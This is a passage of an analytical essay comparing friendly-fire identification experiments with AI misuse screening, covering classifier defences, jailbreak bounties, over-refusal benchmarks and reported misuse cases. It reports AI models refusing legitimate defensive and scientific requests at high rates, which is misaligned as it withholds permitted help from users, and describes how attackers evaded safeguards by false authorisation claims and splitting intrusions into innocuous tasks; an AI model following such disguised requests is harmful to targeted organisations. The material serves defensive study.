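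Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but false alarms rose by about 18 percentage points. The false alarm rate was then probably higher than it was for people with no device in the first experiment, though the two experiments had different participants. An outdated map may therefore be worse than none, because it gives a shooter a specific reason to think that the friend in front of him is an enemy.

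Bryant and Smith warned participants about the lag in one of the delayed blocks, but participants shot friends about as often as in the block where they did not know about it. The warned block always came second, so fatigue or habit might have hidden a small benefit. But participants could still see each figure's weapon, uniform and posture, and whether he was aiming his rifle, which should have been enough to correct many of the map's errors.

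Bryant and Smith attributed the extra false alarms to a shift in the criterion, and the rates support that interpretation better here, because people became readier to shoot. They found no significant change in sensitivity. But if hits stay the same while false alarms rise, sensitivity must fall, so the test may have been too weak to detect the change. If people had only become readier to shoot, training might help, but if the map was supplying false evidence, it needs faster updates.

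A lag of ten seconds was a demanding target set in some military exercises, when tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes, according to a study that Bryant and Smith cite. A map that is minutes out of date can still help commanders keep units apart, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to shoot a particular man who is moving.

### Live fire through dark goggles

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, five silhouettes wore the standard American camouflage pattern and counted as friends, while ten wore a tiger-stripe pattern and counted as enemies. Each silhouette stayed up for three or four seconds, or until a bullet hit it.

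Kogler varied how well the soldiers could see by giving them goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. He also gave them an identification device in some runs but not others. When they pressed a switch on the rifle, they heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. One version of the device identified all five friends, while the other identified three and gave "unknown" for the remaining two. The soldiers knew before each run which version they had.

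The table shows how many friends the soldiers shot. For the less reliable device, it also shows this number as a share of the friends the device failed to identify, assuming soldiers spared every target it identified as a friend. The counts fit that assumption, since no soldier shot more than two friends in any run with that device.

| Light through the goggles | No device | Device that recognised 60% of friends | Share of unrecognised friends shot | Device that recognised every friend |
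| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 24 (71%) | 0 of 60 |
| All | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 180 (21%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 0 of 180 |

The perfect device eliminated friendly fire, and the poor one more than halved it. But the poor device did not protect the friends it failed to identify. Soldiers shot 53 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent of friends when there was no device, a difference too small to show that the device increased their risk. Kogler warned that an unreliable system might increase fratricide if soldiers misused it, but in his experiment the poor device reduced total friendly fire at every light level.

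The soldiers had some reason to treat "unknown" as hostile. With the poor device, ten enemies and two friends in each run produced that answer, so the odds were five to one that the target was an enemy. If a soldier had no other information, shooting would be the better choice unless hitting a friend was more than five times as bad as sparing an enemy. If far more friends than enemies had been in view, shooting would usually have killed a friend.

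Darkness alone had a large effect. With the clearest goggles and no device, the soldiers shot 90 per cent of the enemies and 33 per cent of the friends, a sensitivity of about 1.7. With the darkest, they shot 86 per cent of the enemies and 68 per cent of the friends, a sensitivity of about 0.6. They kept shooting at most of what appeared even when they could hardly tell the patterns apart. The sensitivities pool twelve people with different habits, so they somewhat understate how well a typical individual could see the difference.

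That is close to the best rule if the two errors are equally bad, because two-thirds of the targets were enemies. It also resembles the example in which imitation leaves so little useful evidence that the decider must rely on the base rate and the harm from each error.

Questioning a target did not slow the soldiers down, although Kogler had expected it to. It took 1.9 seconds on average, but they fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with a device and 3.4 without one, apparently because the answer made the decision quicker. They also missed no more enemies with the device than without it. The check had almost no downside in this setting, but the case for verification would be weaker if a real opponent could shoot during those 1.9 seconds.

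### How far people trust an aid

The soldiers relied on the device more when they could see less. After each run, Kogler asked them how much of each decision they had based on vision and how much on the device. The average share for vision fell from 60 per cent with the clearest goggles to 23 per cent with the darkest when they used the poor device, and from 48 to 12 per cent when they used the perfect one. Relying less on eyesight in the dark was sensible, but the soldiers did not give the two devices significantly different weights, although they knew that the poor one would fail to identify two friends in five.

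*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) found a general tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. Ninety-one students looked at 226 slides of military terrain and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with or without the aid, which was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Whatever its accuracy, students over-relied on the aid more often than they wrongly ignored it. The rates were 0.27 for over-reliance and 0.13 for under-reliance.

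The students had to find soldiers rather than decide whose side they were on, so the task involved concealment and not imitation. But over-reliance would be especially dangerous if an enemy could make a device identify him as a friend. Neither Kogler nor Bryant and Smith tested that. Their devices sometimes failed to recognise friends or showed them in the wrong place, but never identified an enemy as a friend. A shooter could therefore trust every friendly identification without risk, and his only difficulty was how to interpret no response.

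Better information about the device might help with that. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied how people use such devices. If half the targets are enemies and the device misses 10 per cent of friends, a target that gets no friendly answer is an enemy 91 per cent of the time. If it misses 40 per cent, the figure drops to 71 per cent. A user who knows the miss rate should therefore demand more evidence before firing in the second case. Researchers can check whether users do this by measuring how their criterion for firing changes.

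*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on this problem. Users' trust did not necessarily match how reliable the system was, but it governed how much they used the system. Users told friend from foe better when the display degraded part of the picture as the information became less reliable. They also relied on the system more appropriately when the reliability information was integrated into the main display rather than shown separately.

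This may explain why the warning about the ten-second lag failed. It told participants that every dot was old, but the dots looked as sharp as before and did not show where the friends might have gone. A blurred circle around each dot, growing as the information aged, would have reminded users that the position was old while they were deciding. This is a guess based on two separate lines of work, and it does not support any specific estimate of the effect on false alarms.

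More recent work also suggests that people's trust in automated advice is hard to correct. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback intended to calibrate trust did not lead people to use automation more accurately or add to the benefits of making the advice more transparent. People can also give too much weight to how an aid presents itself. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 people looked for targets with an imperfect aid and were more willing to follow a highly confident expert version of it. An aid's confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and the Patriot crew trusted a missile symbol on their computer that was wrong.

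Military researchers have since turned to systems that recommend actions as well as identify targets. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studies fighter pilots who control uncrewed aircraft on complex missions. These pilots have to judge both the recommendation and the target, and may have less direct evidence than a rifleman who can see his target.

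### Instructions set much of the criterion

In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, participants worried so much about shooting friends that they were too cautious for the experiment. Before the device tests, the experimenters therefore told participants to stop every enemy quickly because the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage. The story didn't change the targets, but it made failing to shoot an enemy seem worse, which should make people fire on weaker evidence according to the cost-weighted rule.

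After a pilot test, Kogler also added instructions telling his soldiers to shoot every threat on sight and to minimise fire at friends and non-combatants. These orders conflict when a soldier is unsure whether a target is a threat, and neither specifies how many missed enemies would be as bad as one dead friend.

Soldiers resolved that conflict so differently that an average across them does not describe any of them very well. Over three runs without a device, one soldier shot 14 of 15 friends while another shot only one. The cautious soldier missed only a few more enemies, seven of 30 compared with four. The cautious soldier was clearly better at telling the patterns apart, but the other may also have cared less about hitting a cardboard friend.

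The percentage of friends shot in an experiment therefore depends partly on what the experimenter said beforehand, so Kogler's 46 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often military police shoot their comrades. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the same people had the same orders with and without the device.

Actual friendly fire can change the criterion too. In 1991, two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two British armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) reports serving officers' accounts that British units slowed down overnight and trusted American forces much less. Those accounts are anecdotal, and Dean and Handley found no documents that measured the effect. But real deaths affect soldiers more than an instruction about an imaginary orphanage does.

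### What carries over to combat

The experiments don't show whether soldiers handle these decisions better than students. Kogler's military police, in their best light and without a device, shot a third of the friends, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for the civilians in Bryant and Smith's 2009 simulation. But the soldiers had the harder task, because they had to recognise a camouflage pattern at up to 200 metres without cues from the target's weapon, walk or posture. Both groups would have to do the same task to show how much military experience helps.

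The share of enemies is a more serious difference. Half of Bryant and Smith's figures were hostile, as were two-thirds of Kogler's. Hardly anyone at a checkpoint is hostile, so with the same hit and false-alarm rates, harmless people would make up a far larger share of those shot there.

When people know that targets are rare, they set a stricter criterion, as the laboratory subjects described at the start did. Soldiers guarding a quiet road would presumably do the same. But a soldier who sees one bomber among thousands of drivers gets little practice at recognising bombers, and after an attack he may greatly overestimate how common they are. Subjects who are told in advance that ten of every 20 figures will be enemies have neither problem.

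Real danger could push the results either way. A soldier who lets an enemy pass may die, which should make him quicker to fire than a participant in a simulation, who risks nothing. But he also knows that he might kill a friend and have to live with it. The earlier experiment with blurred camouflage found that people leaned towards shooting as the evidence got worse. Real fear might strengthen that tendency, but nobody was in danger in that experiment either.

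Participants in these simulations and live-fire runs also had few ways to put off the decision. They could watch a figure a little longer or query it with a device, but they couldn't shout, call a commander or stop it at a barrier. If they didn't shoot, the target usually left. Soldiers at the Iraqi checkpoints could sometimes use signals and spike mats before deciding whether to shoot. A test that forces a quick choice may therefore overstate how many friends a well-equipped unit would shoot.

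Better devices might also make soldiers bolder. Dean and Handley compare this to driving, where people who feel safer in a car with airbags and better brakes may take more risks. A platoon that trusted its map might move faster, pass closer to other units and fire sooner, which would offset some of the expected reduction in friendly fire. Bryant and Smith's experiment couldn't show this effect because the experimenters kept participants in one spot.

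## Tests of AI models that refuse, abstain or screen

Kogler tested only twelve soldiers, but researchers can measure an AI model's error rates on thousands of cases. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model with a separate screening system refused 95 per cent of attacks, and the screening raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by less than half a percentage point. But if only one request in 100,000 were an attack, those rates would mean about 400 false alarms for each attack caught. Other tests show that models refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and often answer questions that have no answer.

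### A screen trained on written rules

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers have found many ways around that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra defence built at Anthropic, in which separate programs check the model's inputs and outputs.

The developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and rephrase them, and turn some into known types of attack. The developers train the classifiers on this data and a pool of harmless requests. When a new danger appears, they can edit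 the rules and generate new training data.

The input classifier reads each request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer there. That threshold is the criterion, and the developers can set it at any level.

Anthropic set the prototype screen to favour security, then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the contest did not penalise the screen for refusing harmless requests, so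 one that refused everything would have done even better. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and used smaller classifiers. They tested it on 5,000 real conversations and 5,681 attacks. The attacks were all aimed at chemical weapons questions and were of kinds kept out of the training data.

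| | Model's own safety training | With classifiers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks refused | 14% | 95% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so chemists are affected more than the average suggests. The 95 per cent figure applies only to this set of attacks, which the researchers generated automatically. A person who keeps adjusting an attack until it works might succeed more often.

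### A cheap first look and an expensive second one

Some attacks on the older system worked because the output classifier saw the answer without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a check that uses less compute in front of it.

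In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of some of the numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes. This takes almost no extra computation. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A low-compute check would be used the same way under Chow's rule. Anthropic ran this design silently on a month of real traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent on.

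The second check also helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. On the collected attacks, the probe's and the separate classifier's scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. By contrast, several of the Tornado's safeguards depended on the same missing equipment.

The next table compares four systems. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got more than five of the eight target questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The last column compares the classifiers' running costs with one another, not with the cost of the model they protect.

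| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in security is harder to judge because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one, they would expect to find 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none nearly half the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of progress. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, but the bounty and the questions also changed between rounds.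 Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the whole subject, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent of the 2025 paper. Most of this apparent sevenfold improvement seems to come from differences in thresholds, subjects or traffic, because in their own table the older type of classifier has a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

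### False alarms for each attack caught

For a given base rate, the number of false alarms for each true detection is

(false-alarm rate × share benign) / (detection rate × share hostile)

With the 2025 rates of 0.38 and 95 per cent, and one hostile request in 100, this is (0.0038 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.4. If one request in 100,000 is hostile, it is about 400. Over ten million requests, the two cases look like this:

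| | One in 100 hostile | One in 100,000 hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile requests | 100,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 95,000 | 95 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 37,620 | 38,000 |
| False alarms per attack caught | 0.4 | 400 |

The number of wrongly refused users hardly changes, but the benefit falls by a factor of 1,000.

This calculation slightly overstates the classifiers' benefit. The 95 per cent includes attacks the model would have refused anyway, while the 0.38 per cent counts only the extra refusals the classifiers caused. If we count only the extra detections, 81 per cent of attacks, the two results rise to about 0.46 and 470. At the lower base rate, the classifiers are worth having if helping one attacker is more than about 470 times as bad as refusing one legitimate user, ignoring computing costs. That is easy to believe for chemical weapons but much less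 obvious for a request to scan a network for open ports.

The 2026 traffic figure also limits how common hostile requests can be. A system that refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic refuses 50 requests in every 100,000. If only one of the 100,000 is hostile, at least 49 of the 50 refusals are mistakes, however good the classifier is. If one in 100 were hostile, there would be 1,000 hostile requests and the system would miss at least 950 of them. If the system catches at least half of the hostile requests, they can make up no more than one in 1,000 requests. This limit applies only to requests about the weapons the screen covers, and cyber misuse may be far more common.

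### Harmless requests that look harmful

The measurements above count refusals in everyday traffic, where most requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. Over-refusal benchmarks concentrate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The first, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 requests. Among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

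The pattern persists in *SSP-Bench* (2026), which reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between how safe models are on harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of the difference between models therefore seems to be in their criterion for refusing, and a company can improve its model's safety score just by making it refuse more.

Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Anthropic models refused to engage with biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those rates.

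| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Sensitivity (d′) | False alarms per detection, one in 100 hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 1.3 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

Sonnet 5 refused toxins at a slightly higher rate than Opus 4.8, but the difference is within the margin of error, and it refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Someone who looked only at the toxins would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. *BioFirewall* also warns that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard, since it may only reflect a policy on the topic.

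In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of ranking models by refusal rate. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only the target protein, which came from a human, a dangerous germ, or a toxin or organism under special controls. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. To measure how well each model discriminated between targets, they subtracted its refusal rate on the human proteins from its rate on the most tightly controlled ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 78.7 percentage points, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65 per cent smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better than they were at refusing tasks with controlled targets.

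The measure counts every refusal of a request involving a controlled target as correct. This is questionable, because Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research purpose in those prompts, and a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might well be the start of an antidote. A high score therefore shows that a model reacts to the target, but not that it would refuse the right people. Their separate control, 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, is easier to interpret. Eight of the models refused these at least 95 per cent of the time. Three others, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, refused about 1 per cent of the time, so their low rates of over-refusal are not evidence of good screening.

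Counting misses is harder than counting false alarms. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two automated graders agreed almost perfectly about which harmless requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990), but the correlation was only 0.356 when they judged whether borderline answers were harmful. A refusal is easy to recognise, while deciding whether a half-useful answer would help an attacker takes expertise and some guesswork. The same audit found that a model could refuse few requests on one over-refusal benchmark and many on another.

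The best evidence about real users comes from a contest in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that the students made to AI models. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 per cent for requests about analysing malicious software. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the errors arose because defenders need to discuss the same tools as attackers, and that is still true.

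The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the rest. The requests that mentioned authorisation may have concerned more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused ones without the claim, and the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that fall could be chance, since models may answer differently on a second try. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) also found that four small models refused harmless requests more often when the requests began with a claim of official authority that the model could not check.

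This can be defended. Anyone can type a claim of authority, and if attackers do so more often than honest users, the claim is evidence of hostility. The soldiers in Shejaiya reasoned this way about the white flag. But treating the claim as hostile penalizes honest users who explain themselves, and an attacker who learns of the pattern can leave the claim out.

Models acting as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have shown the opposite fault. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for which hacking tasks an agent should refuse in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. Six of the eight leading models they tested refused almost none of those tasks.

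### The same words from different people

The hardest case for a screen is when an attacker and a defender send exactly the same text. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this problem, since the same assistance can serve both. Several tests approximate this case.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) kept each query fixed and varied the context. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's description, it has 450 queries, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Context strongly affected what people thought acceptable, and commercial models often disagreed with them when the context was safe. But the context was supplied as part of the text, with nothing to suggest it was false, whereas a real attacker would falsely claim the safe context. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*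 (2025) tests models on requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular group of users, so the model again needs information about the user.

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also kept the wording fixed, but varied the earlier conversation. They tested eight models on 50 ambiguous security questions from a public forum. The models complied fully 75.3 per cent of the time when the question stood alone, and between 57.8 and 81.0 per cent when it followed an earlier conversation, depending on the conversation. Nobody's intentions had changed, so at least some of those decisions must have been wrong. Responses to clearly benign questions varied much less. Even after the history that most discouraged compliance on the ambiguous questions, the models complied with 397 of 400 benign ones.

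None of these tests pairs identical text with different hidden intentions. Such a test would have little point for a program that sees only the text, because the program's sensitivity would be zero. The impossibility result that Ball and colleagues proved for input filters depends on limited computing power, but this limit would hold with any amount of computing because the text lacks the information needed to distinguish the intentions.

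Such a test would make sense for a complete service, which may also have the account's history or have verified the user's identity. Researchers would need matched requests from real defenders and real attackers, and account data for both. Campbell and colleagues have the defenders' half of this data, and companies presumably hold some of the attackers' half, from attackers they have caught.

### Between helping and refusing

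A service that can't tell who is asking can still limit what it gives everyone. *CyberDualEval* (2026) illustrates the range of possible limits in computer security by dividing each of 430 tasks into explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it exists, and building a working attack. The explanation is useful to a defender and gives an attacker relatively little help.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe completions", a method that focuses on what the answer contains. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline and suggest safer alternatives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the intent a request suggested. One of them, o3, fully answered a question about setting off a firework material but refused another that asked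 for the same information in slightly different words.

In training, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

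OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often, and its safe answers were also more helpful. GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so this comparison alone doesn't show that safe completions caused the improvement. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version with safe completions again did better on dual-use prompts. Human reviewers then compared the models in each pair on up to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

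| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller models: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Smaller models: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders judged 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. Under the cost-weighted rule, the middle option makes both errors less harmful, because an undetected attacker gets less and a wrongly suspected user gets something. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more modest approach, making refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses.

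Partial help works only if honest users want the general part of the answer. A defender who needs to prove that a patch works may want the same detail as an attacker. Counting refusals would also miss users who got an answer but not the help they wanted. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 leading models often gave hedged or incomplete help on the controlled targets without formally refusing.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a different middle option that the company has tried. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's argument that this is far better for users than a refusal, and its early figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch.

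A company has a reason to accept more false alarms when each one does less harm. If nearly 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch, that is about 100 times the earlier system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, though the comparison is rough because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Independent testers noticed the effect straight away. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the classifiers cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. Because these were benchmark questions, the interventions were presumably almost all false alarms. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the model passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6 per cent of those that went to the older Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0 per cent. Those figures imply that the safeguards diverted about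 15 per cent of the tasks.

Anthropic defended the tradeoff in biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the next version, Fable 5.1, it applied similar reasoning to computer security. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin that would still block some benign work. It reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than on the less capable Opus 5. This is consistent with the cost-weighted rule, but it also means that each increase in capability will lead to more legitimate work being blocked unless the classifiers improve as fast. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety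 measures could keep up.

A model can also put off the decision by asking what the user is trying to do. The system card for Sonnet 5 says the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which Anthropic counts as an improvement. Asking lets an honest user clear up a misunderstanding, but it's a weak check against imitation because a liar can answer too.

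### Declining for lack of knowledge

Models are also poor at declining questions they can't answer, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or have no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signals in reasoning models that distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet the models still failed to abstain. The models apparently had some of the information they needed, but training had not led them to use it.

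Models may guess rather than abstain partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

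If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, an error costs 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent sure should answer, because it expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points. At 90 per cent the expected score is exactly zero, and at 80 per cent it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

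The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both take a 100-question test, and each has a 98 per cent chance of answering correctly on 60 questions and a 50 per cent chance on the other 40. One model answers every question, while the other abstains on those 40.

| | Answers everything | Abstains on the doubtful 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected correct answers | 78.8 | 58.8 |
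| Expected errors | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 78.8 | 58.8 |
| Score with t = 0.9 | −112 | 48 |

Developers who train models to do well on ordinary tests are training them to guess. The proposed rule is Chow's rule with the penalty stated.

A model also has to be able to follow the instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success in training a single language model to adjust to whatever confidence target the user states. Models from earlier attempts behaved much the same whatever the target was.

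*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 384 pairs of requests that are as alike as possible apart from the reason the model should decline. For example, both requests in a pair might ask how to find someone's phone number. The researchers also match each request with one that the model should answer, so they can isolate the internal signal that goes with each reason for refusing.

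Confidence targets would not work for misuse screening in their present form. Letting users choose t makes sense for questions of fact, but an attacker who could choose the level of suspicion required for a refusal would set it as high as possible.

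## Disguised requests in AI services people use

AI developers publish accounts of some of the attackers they have caught. Many of these attackers claimed an ordinary job or a research purpose, and a single request seldom gave them away. Developers have since tried to learn more about who is asking and to limit how much someone can obtain with a successful disguise.

### Spies who said they were security testers

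In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Companies do hire people to test their systems by attacking them, so the story gave an innocent reason for almost any request the group might make.

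The group's software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to begin an intrusion and what to steal. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. At the peak of the activity, Claude was carrying out several operations a second. An attacker can't easily hide this speed, because slowing to a human pace would lose much of the advantage of using an AI system. But speed doesn't prove an attack, since an honest testing firm may automate its work too.

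Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations, and later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It did not say how long the group had been active before anyone noticed, so outsiders can't judge how quickly Anthropic detected the campaign. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes invented findings, including passwords that did not work. More reliable models would remove that obstacle.

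### Disguises in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. For three of them, Anthropic explains how it found the operation and what followed.

| Operation | What the requests looked like | How Anthropic found it | What followed |
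| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic | Mostly routine work for a local radio station | A tip from an outside research group | Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for similar operations |
| Guided-rocket developers in Yemen | Software engineering, with the purpose hidden | An internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group already had simulation tools that did not need Claude |
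| Platform that gave virologists access from countries Anthropic does not serve | Help with a grant application | A classifier blocked a request, and staff investigated | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days |

Other users gave false roles or purposes. A China-based user working on a defence against torpedoes posed as an American defence manufacturer. A buyer for Russian customers said some sensitive instruments were for civilian biomedical work. The buyer's requests for prices and tender documents were so ordinary that Anthropic called this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify.

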